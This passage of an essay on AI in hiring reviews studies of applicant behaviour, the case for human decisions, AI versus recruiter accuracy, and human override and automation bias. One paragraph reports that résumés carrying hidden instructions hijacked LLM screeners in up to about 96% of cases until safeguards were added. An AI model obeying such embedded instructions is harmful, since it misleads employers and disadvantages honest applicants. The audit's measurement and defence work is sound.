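*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) found the opposite effect on applications. Its 1,191 participants in the UK first did timed sums, then wrote a short job application describing their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. Each participant decided whether to apply under each of four arrangements. Applying paid £16 if the evaluator ranked the application first out of four and nothing otherwise, while not applying paid a guaranteed £4. The AI was GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI.

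| Who evaluates | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human, with AI advice | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| AI, with human advice | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| AI alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

When the AI judged alone, applications fell by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 among men. The fall came mainly from less competitive people. The researchers had identified them earlier by letting participants choose between earning 40p for every correct sum and competing against three others for £1.60 per sum, with nothing for the losers. Among those who chose not to compete, applications fell by about 4 points for women and slightly more for men. Competitive men applied about as often whoever the judge was. Competitive women applied somewhat less often when the AI was the judge, though this could be due to chance.

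Among less competitive women, 20.0% applied when a human decided with AI advice, compared with 23.4% when the human decided alone. The evidence for this drop is weak, but less competitive men showed no such drop. These women also had the most to lose by not applying, because the AI gave them higher scores than any other group.

### How both results can be true

Avery and colleagues model the decision to apply with a simple condition. A person applies if

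chance of getting the job × value of the job − cost of applying ≥ value of the alternative.

In the British experiment the job was worth £16 and the alternative £4, so someone who cared only about her average earnings would apply if she thought she had at least a 25% chance of getting the job. An AI evaluator can raise her estimate of that chance by removing the bias she expects from a person, or lower it because she doubts that the AI will recognise a good application.

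Suppose a woman thinks her application deserves a 30% chance of success. She expects a human evaluator's bias to cut this to 22% and an AI's errors to cut it to 27%, so she applies only if the AI is the judge. A man thinks his application deserves a 27% chance. He expects no bias from a human but expects the AI to cut his chance to 24%, so he applies only if a human is the judge. Using the AI has opposite effects on whether they apply, even though both expect it to lower their chances by three percentage points.

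These invented numbers fit the settings of the two experiments. Women applying for a web developer job were entering a field where many expected discrimination. In the British experiment, Irlenbusch and colleagues told half the evaluators the applicants' gender and hid it from the rest, which made no detectable difference to who applied. If few women there expected a human to mark them down for being women, the AI had little bias to remove, leaving only the doubts about its judgment.

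A simpler explanation is that the American result was unusual. Only about 170 of the 726 applicants were women. An overlapping team later ran a larger experiment, again with tech jobs in the US. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) asked 2,535 applicants to record answers to interview questions and told them whether an AI or a hiring team would evaluate the recordings. Completion was 3 percentage points lower with AI evaluation, a difference that could be due to chance, and there was no detectable difference between men's and women's responses. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain for women, relative to men, of anywhere near 30 points.

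Written answers differ from recordings, and opinions of AI may have changed between 2021 and 2024. Still, given the later result, employers can't safely assume that announcing an AI evaluator will bring in more women. Expected bias can explain why AI attracts some applicants in some settings, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The format of the interview mattered much more than who evaluated it. Only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% of the 94 people invited to answer the same questions live on Zoom. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a separate survey, people in similar occupations rated recorded interviews 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and live ones 7.8. They also thought that an employer using recorded interviews had invited more of their competitors. Many people may therefore mind having nobody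 to talk to more than having software assess what they say, though the fear of having a lower chance of getting the job probably matters too.

People who apply to employers that use AI in hiring do not necessarily accept the practice. The job seekers in the conjoint experiment rated their intention to apply to such employers at 3.24 out of 5, but rated the employers' right to make decisions this way at 2.85.

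### Does an employer owe applicants a human decision?

Most job seekers prefer a human decision, but a preference does not by itself create an obligation. People might also prefer an interviewer of their own age or from their own town, and an employer would not owe them one. Someone who thinks that applicants have a right to a human decision needs an argument like this:

1. An employer owes each applicant consideration as an individual.
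2. It owes her the reasons for its decision.
3. Someone must be answerable to her for the decision.
4. Only a human decision can provide all of this.

In the best-known case for individual consideration, *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that human judgment serves what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A statistical model can't do this because it only generalises from other cases. If Ines scores 64, that score is based on how people with similar records fared in the past. More data may make the score more accurate, but it will still be based on how other people fared.

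People judge by category too. A recruiter who thinks that applicants from big firms are inflexible is also generalising, from fewer cases and without writing the rule down. In the second part of the 2024 study by Avery and colleagues, professionals from the tech sector who evaluated the applications scored women substantially lower than men when they could see the names, and equally when they couldn't. A person can at least notice that a generalisation doesn't fit and set it aside, but that doesn't help Ines if the recruiter has 30 seconds for her application. Binns acknowledges that under individual justice, a judge who is free to depart from the rule for one applicant will treat similar applicants differently.

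LLMs make this premise harder to assess. Unlike a model that works from a fixed list of features, an LLM can take into account that Ines ran payroll for a much larger firm, even if nobody foresaw such a case. An LLM may sometimes give her more individual consideration than a hurried recruiter would, if that only requires that the facts of her case can affect the result. But it may not give her any if individual consideration requires someone who understands what the job would mean to her. People who disagree about AI hiring often seem to disagree about which of these is required, without saying so.

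One objection to the premise about reasons is that people give false ones. A letter that mentions "many strong candidates" does not explain a rejection, and the German loan officers gave customers reasons that had played no part in the decision. A decision made by software can be easier to explain accurately. The hiring algorithm in the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues was a single equation, so its designers could tell every worker exactly why it had ranked them as it did.

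But a complete explanation of this kind does not always give a reason that an employer could defend. A man who asks why the algorithm rejected him could learn that it deducted 0.34 points because he is a man. The explanation would be true, and he would be right to complain. Applicants presumably want a justification, and someone has to defend it, so the demand for reasons depends on the demand for someone answerable.

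Human decision-makers often avoid answering for their decisions. A recruiter can blame the panel, the panel can blame company policy, and most rejected applicants never learn who decided. An employer can also answer for a decision its software made, just as it answers for decisions made by staff who have since left. But an answer is useful to Ines only if it comes from someone with the power to change the result. If she shows that the software misread her job title, a person who can only repeat the score hasn't really answered her.

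This makes the final premise the weakest. A person can have the power to change a decision without having made it. An employer could let software decide, give applicants its reasons, and have someone with the power to overturn rejections review any that an applicant disputes. That would meet the demands for reasons and for someone answerable, and it would give individual consideration to applicants who ask for it.

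The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by the state. Huq finds that no general right to a human decision can be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, or by individual treatment, and proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This would protect applicants as a group better than a tired or prejudiced recruiter would. It offers less to an applicant like Ines, because a system can meet a high standard overall and still be wrong about her.

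Despite these objections, a decision by a person can mean something that a decision by a machine cannot. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Bauer and Gill (2024) in which a human decision-maker could override a score that the person being judged had seen. The people affected perceived the override as a genuine act of kindness. Software that raised the same score would presumably not have seemed kind. But only a person can reject someone out of contempt, and an applicant who has been treated with contempt before may prefer a judge that is incapable of it.

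For that reason, a right to choose human review is easier to defend than a rule that a person must decide every case. With an opt-out or an appeal, Ines can insist on a human, and a woman who expects prejudice from the hiring team can stay with the software. Some laws already give people a right to human review. Its value to applicants depends on whether the employer has enough people to do the reviews, because if all 150 rejected applicants for the payroll job appeal, a recruiter has to read 150 applications.

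## Whether AI systems choose better than people do

A recruiter who reads all 150 applications that the software rejected helps the applicants only if she judges them more accurately than it did. Managers who refuse to delegate decisions to software are mistaken only if it chooses at least as well as they do. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as a good choice.

### Four measures of a good choice

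The easiest way to test hiring software is to run it on old applications and count how often it agrees with the recruiters' decisions. Software can't beat recruiters on this test, because the test treats their decisions as correct. Zhao and Wei mention a comparison in which GPT-4 and recruiters agreed only to a limited extent about real résumés, but that doesn't show which of them was wrong.

Another measure is whether the applicants the software favours pass a later interview or get an offer. This works best if the interviewer doesn't know whom the software favoured. Even then, it measures one person's opinion of someone who hasn't yet done the job.

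Retention, whether a new employee is still there after a month or a year, is easy to record. It matters a great deal in call centres, where by some estimates up to 60% of US staff leave each year. But it is an imperfect measure of a good hire, because people also stay when they have nowhere better to go, and good employees leave for better jobs.

Most employers care mainly about job performance, which is the hardest outcome to measure. An employer can count a payroll clerk's errors, but in many jobs the only record of performance is a manager's rating, and managers may be generous when they rate employees they chose.

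### The applicants nobody hired

Employers see how well applicants perform only if they hire them, which can mislead employers who compare software with recruiters. Suppose a call centre hired 50 of 200 applicants, and 35 of them (70%) did well. It then tests new software on the old applications. The software would also have picked 50 people, but the recruiters hired only 30 of them, so nobody knows how the other 20 would have done. Of the 30 who were hired, 24 (80%) did well, which looks better than the recruiters' 70%.

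Nobody knows how the software's other 20 choices would have done, because the recruiters rejected them. The software's success rate across all 50 choices could be anywhere from 48% (24 out of 50), if none of those 20 would have done well, to 88% (44 out of 50), if all of them would have. The 80% also makes the software look better because the recruiters had approved those 30 people too.

Looking only at the people hired can also make good software seem useless. Suppose recruiters hire applicants with low scores only if they are outstanding in the interview. Those few will probably do well, perhaps as well as employees with high scores. The employer may then conclude that the score predicts nothing, even though it might have predicted performance well among all 200 applicants.

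The experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, in which the equation chose better than the managers, avoided this problem because every worker did the job task. With real vacancies, researchers can assign applicants to different procedures at random and compare the results for everyone assigned to each. They can also follow applicants into jobs with other employers.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing formulas with human judges long before LLMs existed. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies of two ways to turn information about an applicant, such as test results and interview ratings, into a prediction. The mechanical method applies the same formula to everyone, while the holistic method has an expert weigh the information in her head.

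Mechanical predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, and holistic ones 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of *r* implies that the applicant with the better prediction turns out to be the better worker in this share of random pairs:

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π.

That comes to about 65% for the formulas and 59% for the experts. The experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well. A likely reason is that people are inconsistent, giving a test result a lot of weight for one applicant and little for the next.

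The comparison between formulas and people is good evidence for using a formula to combine information, but much weaker evidence for letting an LLM choose. People had usually collected the information that went into these formulas, so the comparison doesn't show who should conduct the interviews. An LLM, unlike a formula, may also give different answers when it receives the same figures.

### Better interviews, with people still deciding

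The largest experiment with current AI, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), is about collecting information. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

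The agent and the recruiters used the same interview guide, with up to 14 topics, and could adapt their follow-up questions. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer a job.

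An earlier version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), gives the detailed results.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed after a month. The last increase came from more people starting work, since 82% of those who started were still there after a month in both groups. AI interviews seem to have produced more hires of about the same quality.

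That was a real gain for this firm, which had a steady demand for staff and let recruiters hire anyone above a certain standard. If the recruiters had merely lowered that standard, the extra hires would probably have done worse. The 2026 version adds productivity data, which show no decline, although Zhao and Wei note that only some hires had performance records and that the three measures covered different groups of them.

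The firm's recruiters had expected AI to do worse. Of the 173 who answered a survey after the experiment, 61% predicted lower-quality interviews and 48% lower retention, while only 13% predicted higher retention. Most of them had already evaluated interviews the AI had conducted, so experience with the system had evidently not corrected their view. This suggests that distrust explains some of the reluctance among professionals.

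Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to consistency. When many recruiters interview in their own ways, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the recruiters. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But some of the gain may come from having recruiters evaluate interviews they didn't conduct. Recruiters who held an interview also evaluated it, whereas those who evaluated an AI interview had never spoken to the applicant. Recruiters gave the AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, and relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding.

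AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one.

Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI agent, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. The agent itself called anyone who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which makes the 78% weaker evidence of a preference. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

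A recruiter made every offer in the experiment, no matter who held the interview, so the results can't show whether AI would make better hiring decisions. To find out, researchers would have to give recruiters and an AI system the same interviews and test results, let each decide on a random half of the applicants, and compare the people they hired.

### What an AI's ratings add

On micro1, the AI also does part of the judging by rating applicants' skills. In the first of their two experiments there, Aka and colleagues studied 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's report, and others saw only the résumé and its match score. Hiring managers then interviewed the 140 shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had picked them. Of the applicants picked with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the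 others. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be between about 1 and 34 percentage points.

The second experiment tested the whole procedure on the applicants for the junior software engineer job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people who had been invited to an AI interview and 35 who had not. In the first group 54% passed, compared with 34% in the second. With only 70 people shortlisted, this 20-point difference could be due to chance.

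The report probably helped because résumés had become poor evidence of skill. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency, and 7.5% had listed three. An independent software developer who checked 60 interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills. When recruiters could see the report, they shortlisted people with slightly weaker résumés but much better skill ratings.

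But the alternative in both experiments was no interview before the shortlist. Half an hour with a competent human interviewer might have helped just as much, though no employer could afford that for thousands of applicants. The pass rate also reflects the hiring manager's opinion rather than performance in the job. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

The pass rate also doesn't show how many good applicants were missed. Three quarters of those invited to the AI interview in the second experiment, about 19,000 people, never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. Dropping out had little to do with how well applicants were likely to do in the interview, so many of those 19,000 were probably qualified. An employer can hire a better engineer this way while overlooking far more qualified people than before.

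### Scoring the same interviews

Avery and colleagues collected recorded interviews with American tech applicants for their 2026 study. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job or role, who had gone from unemployment into work, and who held a senior position.

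The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, as did the scores' predictive power. The recruiters' opinion of the first answer influenced their scores for later ones, and they bunched their ratings together, which made good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. The AI tool did better than people even though it had learned from human experts' ratings of more than 125,000 interviews. A model trained on that many ratings can learn what experts tend to agree on without learning the mistakes they make when tired. Its advantage may be much the same as that of Kuncel's formulas.

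Later employment is a rough measure of an applicant's quality, because someone who stays in a good job counts as less successful than someone who moves to a worse job. Some of the other employers who filled the new jobs may have used the same tool, which belongs to an interview platform used by more than 60% of the Fortune 100. If they did, its scores would predict employment partly because they helped determine who was hired. The tool is built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the result may not hold for the LLMs that employers use now.

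### How steady LLMs are as judges

For newer models, the most useful test is *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of four LLMs whose weights are public: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers had another LLM write a suitable résumé for each of 14 jobs, then produced variants that lacked up to three required qualifications or had up to three extra ones. They therefore knew which of two résumés was stronger and could check whether each LLM identified it.

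How well the LLMs' assessments reflected changes to a résumé depended heavily on the type of answer requested. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected the changes best, and a choice between "shortlist" and "reject" reflected them worst. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, but still shortlisted the applicant every time. When the LLMs checked résumés against a list of qualifications, they detected between 26% and 87% of the missing requirements, depending on the model.

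Having the LLMs compare two résumés directly was no safer, because all four tended to favour the second one they read. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The models also shortlisted candidates at different scores. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3 would therefore shortlist Ines, who scored 64, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reject her.

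The audit shows that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will screen résumés, so an employer has to test the model together with the question it will answer and the cut-off it will use. The audit doesn't show that LLMs are worse than recruiters, because no recruiters judged the same résumés, and people are also influenced by what they read first. It also leaves out the leading proprietary models, which may be more consistent.

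Applicants can hide instructions in their résumés that an LLM may follow, a weakness human recruiters mostly don't share. In the audit, such attempts succeeded up to about 96% of the time without safeguards. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions brought this below 6%, though the improvement varied between models. Requests for exceptions from staff with no authority to make them also often succeeded, but explicit rules about who may make exceptions cut their success rate from about 65% to 1%.

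### Bias, and a taste for machine-written text

Roy and colleagues also put different names on identical résumés. They found no systematic penalty for Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, and little or no bias in a parallel test with US surnames. Some earlier audits had found clear differences, including one they cite in which several LLMs gave higher scores to résumés with women's names and lower scores to those with Black men's names. Bias therefore seems to vary between models and tests, so finding little bias in one model doesn't show that another is unbiased.

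A model with no average bias can still treat two people very differently. GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. With a pass mark of 60, the first applicant would be rejected. The researchers picked this example after the scoring, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service, where overall equality concealed disparities by age and salary. The data couldn't show whether the software or the staff had caused them.

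AI may be fairer than human recruiters in some settings. The tool that Avery and colleagues tested scored women about 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and applicants from under-represented racial minorities about 0.21 higher. Shortlists based on its scores included over 10 percentage points more women. These differences alone don't prove that the recruiters were biased, since the AI could have been too generous, but its scores were also better predictors than the recruiters' scores. In the Philippines, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person, though only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it.

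Many applicants now write their résumés with an LLM, and the model that evaluates them may favor its own style, a newer kind of bias unrelated to demographics. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Roy and colleagues' audit could not detect this bias because an LLM wrote all of its résumés. If employers screen this way, applicants have a strong incentive to let an LLM write for them, which makes résumés even less informative.

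### When every employer makes the same mistake

All of this evidence compares one AI system with one group of recruiters. Applicants usually apply to several employers, so it also matters whether different employers make the same mistakes.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five switch to one AI system that wrongly rejects only 10%, and apply it with the same requirements, each employer halves its wrongful rejections. But all five now reject the same people, so 1,000 in every 10,000 qualified applicants are rejected everywhere.

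Recruiters share prejudices, so different recruiters can make the same mistakes. Employers that use the same model also set different requirements and pass marks, so they may not all reject the same applicants. It is hard to find out how often a shared model leads many employers to reject the same person, because employers don't see each other's rejections.

Employers can also make worse hires overall if they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any employer's own judgment, as the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). An employer that loses its first choice to a competitor moves on to the next name on the same ranking, without a second opinion that might have caught an error.

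### Where the premise holds

The case for letting machines choose is strongest when someone has already turned the relevant facts into numbers, such as test results and structured interview ratings, and a formula only has to combine them. A manager who combines the same numbers in her head usually predicts job performance less accurately than the formula does.

AI also seems to be at least as good as people at conducting structured interviews for entry-level jobs with many applicants, judged by offers, starts and early retention. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The evidence also favours AI for rating interviews for junior and mid-level tech jobs, but it is based on later interviews and employment, not performance at work.

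The AI's advantage probably shrinks with seniority. Aka and colleagues used records of 4,372 past candidates to test how well a model could distinguish those who passed the final interview from those who failed. Given one of each, a model that used only conventional information ranked the candidate who passed higher 62% of the time for junior jobs and 78% for others. Adding the AI interview raised these figures to 79% and 86%. More experienced applicants have a track record, so the AI interview adds less new information.

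Employers can't assume that an LLM screens résumés better than people do. That may be true for a particular model, job and pass mark, but they have to check, and the check should include some of the applicants the system would reject.

There is least evidence about the final decision. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei analysed establishes that an AI system can safely make it, and field experiments with full automation, such as one in Ghana, are rare. An AI system would probably do better than a recruiter who insists on personally holding hundreds of near-identical call-centre interviews. It may also choose a finance director better than a manager would, but nobody can yet show this.

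## AI that advises and AI that decides

Employers can use both AI and a manager's judgment, and the usual compromise is for the AI to advise and a person to decide. Managers keep their authority over the decision, and the public objects less than when AI decides. Some laws also require human oversight.

When software scores applicants and a recruiter decides, employers expect to keep a person in charge and to make better choices, but they may get only one of these benefits or neither. A recruiter who ignores every score stays in charge but gains nothing from the software. If she accepts every score, she chooses as well as the software does, but her authority is only formal. To get both benefits, she has to follow the software most of the time and override it when her own choice would be better.

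### When overrides improve the choice

Suppose a manager has to choose between two applicants for the payroll job, one of whom would do better than the other. The AI recommends the better one with probability *a*. The manager overrides the AI at rate *x* when it is right and at rate *y* when it is wrong. Together they pick the better applicant if the AI is right and she follows it, or if the AI is wrong and she overrides it. The probability of this is

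*a* × (1 − *x*) + (1 − *a*) × *y*.

The AI alone would be right with probability *a*. Compared with that, the manager loses *a* × *x* by rejecting good advice and gains (1 − *a*) × *y* by rejecting bad advice. She therefore improves on the AI only if

*y* / *x* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

In the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, the algorithm picked the better worker in 67% of pairs. With *a* = 0.67, the right-hand side is 0.67 / 0.33, or 2.03, so a manager would have to be more than twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

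| How the manager uses the advice | Overrides when the AI is right (*x*) | Overrides when the AI is wrong (*y*) | Share of overrides that are right | Chance of picking the better applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 0% | 0% | – | 67.0% |
| Overrides it at random | 10% | 10% | 33% | 63.6% |
| Overrides it mostly when it is wrong | 5% | 30% | 75% | 73.6% |
| Ignores it and decides herself | 44% | 56% | 39% | 56.0% |

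The last row uses the managers' own accuracy in that experiment, 56%, and assumes that their mistakes had nothing to do with the algorithm's.

With two applicants, the condition means that overrides help only if more than half of them are right. A manager who overrides one recommendation in ten at random replaces the better applicant with the worse one in two thirds of her overrides. A manager who mostly spots the wrong recommendations overrides more often, about 13% of the time, and does much better, so an employer can't tell which kind of manager it has by counting overrides.

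A better AI makes the condition harder to meet. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the manager has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. More applicants also make it harder, because an override can replace one poor choice with another. If only half of the manager's overrides of wrong recommendations lead to the right person, the ratio she needs with the algorithm that is right 67% of the time doubles from about 2 to about 4.

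Even a manager who fails the condition may do better with the AI than without it. A manager who overrides the AI at random is right 63.6% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone but better than the 56% managers achieved by themselves. So whether the compromise improves the choice depends on whether the employer would otherwise have left it to the manager or to the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are worse at a task than the AI also have trouble telling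 which of its recommendations are wrong.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Some managers often chose a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available. Their hires left sooner than those of managers who rarely did this and had similar applicants. If managers had overridden the ratings mainly because they knew something the test had missed, their hires should have stayed longer. The firms did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer overrides, and retention is only a rough measure of the quality of a hire. Still, the result suggests that managers' overrides often do not improve on the test's ratings.

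### Advice that people ignore

The most direct comparison of AI that advises with AI that screens comes from Ghana. In *Automation with Generative AI?*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott describe an experiment using GPT-4 in July and August 2023 at Lead for Ghana, a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools.

Under the registered plan, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023), applicants answered six open questions, and one of the organisation's evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 6 against fixed criteria. Applicants with an average of at least 3 went on to in-depth interviews, which determined who got an offer. GPT-4 scored answers against the same criteria. The researchers randomly assigned each application to one of four procedures: an evaluator alone, an evaluator who saw GPT-4's scores, an evaluator who saw its scores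 and reasons, or GPT-4 alone.

When GPT-4 screened alone, hiring success was 11 percentage points, or 73%, higher than when evaluators screened alone, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 26%. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, describes the gain in *AI for Social Good* as more offers and hires at the interview stage. Giving evaluators GPT-4's advice improved neither the results nor their productivity. According to Awuah and colleagues, the evaluators systematically disregarded the advice because they thought GPT-4 couldn't tell which answers were signs of a good teacher.

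The evaluators were wrong about that, since the applicants GPT-4 chose did better in interviews than the ones they chose. The evaluators were fully in charge and used their authority to ignore advice that would have helped. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when AI decides alone, because GPT-4 only screened applicants, and people interviewed those who passed and made the offers.

Evaluators also had to enter their own scores before they saw GPT-4's, and could then revise their own. This order stops people from just copying a machine's score, but it may also have made the advice easier to dismiss, because accepting it meant admitting that their first score was wrong. All the evaluators with AI assistance worked in this order, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered.

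The size of the gain probably depends on how well the evaluators worked without AI. In VoxDev's *What role can (should) economists play in shaping the future of AI?* (2025), Yanagizawa-Drott says that the organisation's reviewers were often overburdened and not consistently thorough, so GPT-4 might have had less of an advantage over recruiters with more time. The finding that advice made no difference is less certain than the gain from automation. The researchers had hoped for at least 400 applications, or about 100 for each procedure, and they could easily have missed a small improvement with samples that small.

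In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found related mistakes among radiologists, who gave too little weight to an AI's predictions and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. A recruiter could do the same. If an inflated job title on a résumé raises both her opinion of the candidate and the AI's score, their agreement should add much less to her confidence than a reference from a former employer would. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital does best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

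### Advice that people follow

In other research, people have followed AI advice far too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI, which in some cases favoured applicants of a particular race. An earlier version of the paper reports that participants without AI advice chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. With advice, their choices closely matched the AI's, whichever group it favoured and however strong its bias. When the bias was severe, they followed the AI about 90% of the time.

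The experiment included no HR professionals, as Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) point out in *Resume-ing Control*, although the headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, refers to the participants as recruiters. People who screen applicants for a living might have resisted the AI's recommendations more.

Whether this was automation bias is also debatable, since the information in front of the participants may not have contradicted the AI. People without advice preferred neither group, so the résumés probably gave little reason to choose one applicant over another. When applicants are that close, following the AI is a reasonable way to decide, and no single recommendation looks like a mistake. The discrimination only becomes visible across many decisions. A recruiter who checks applications one at a time could therefore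 have a sensible reason to approve each recommendation and still pass on nearly all of the AI's bias.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters review 44 résumés each for a software engineering position, with an incentive to choose well. The recruiters had to judge the applicants' ability in maths, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' answers. Dell'Acqua also randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received.

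Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, according to Dell'Acqua's summary for the Innovation Growth Lab. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people having less reason to make an effort when the AI is good. Checking a recommendation takes about as long whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, three checks in ten uncover a mistake, but at 95%, only one in twenty does. A recruiter who rarely finds a mistake will eventually stop checking.

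A more accurate AI can make the final decisions worse. In an invented example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and a recruiter who doesn't trust it catches 60% of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 5% of its good recommendations. Together they are right 84.5% of the time. The employer then buys an AI that is right 80% of the time. The recruiter relaxes and catches only 20% of its mistakes, while still overriding 5% of its good recommendations. Together they are right 80% of the time, which is worse than before and no better than the new AI alone. An employer therefore can't learn how good its hiring decisions will be by testing the AI by itself.

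According to Kaya and Bogers, the more experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using the higher-quality AI. Perhaps the experienced recruiters had more to contribute when they paid attention, so their performance suffered more when they stopped.

People may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Someone who relies on the algorithm because she can't judge the case herself might miss even a bad mistake, because she has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

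It isn't clear why the evaluators in Ghana ignored good advice while Wilson's participants accepted biased advice. The evaluators had chosen teachers before, already had a low opinion of GPT-4, and had committed to a score. Wilson's participants were not professionals and had to choose between applicants who looked about equally good. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

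### Experts who barely react to the score

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with admissions officers at a highly selective American university. The university gave the officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on how likely the applicant was to get in. The researchers built two models in the same way but trained them on slightly different years of past admissions. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle. The officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random.

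If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when the officers happened to see the higher one. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when it showed officers the higher score and 4.0% when it showed them the lower one. The difference, 0.42 percentage points, could be due to chance, and it didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

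Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. That conclusion is reasonable for the average applicant, but the margin of error still allows a difference of up to about 1.1 percentage points. When only 4% of applicants get in, a difference that large would raise someone's chances by about a quarter.

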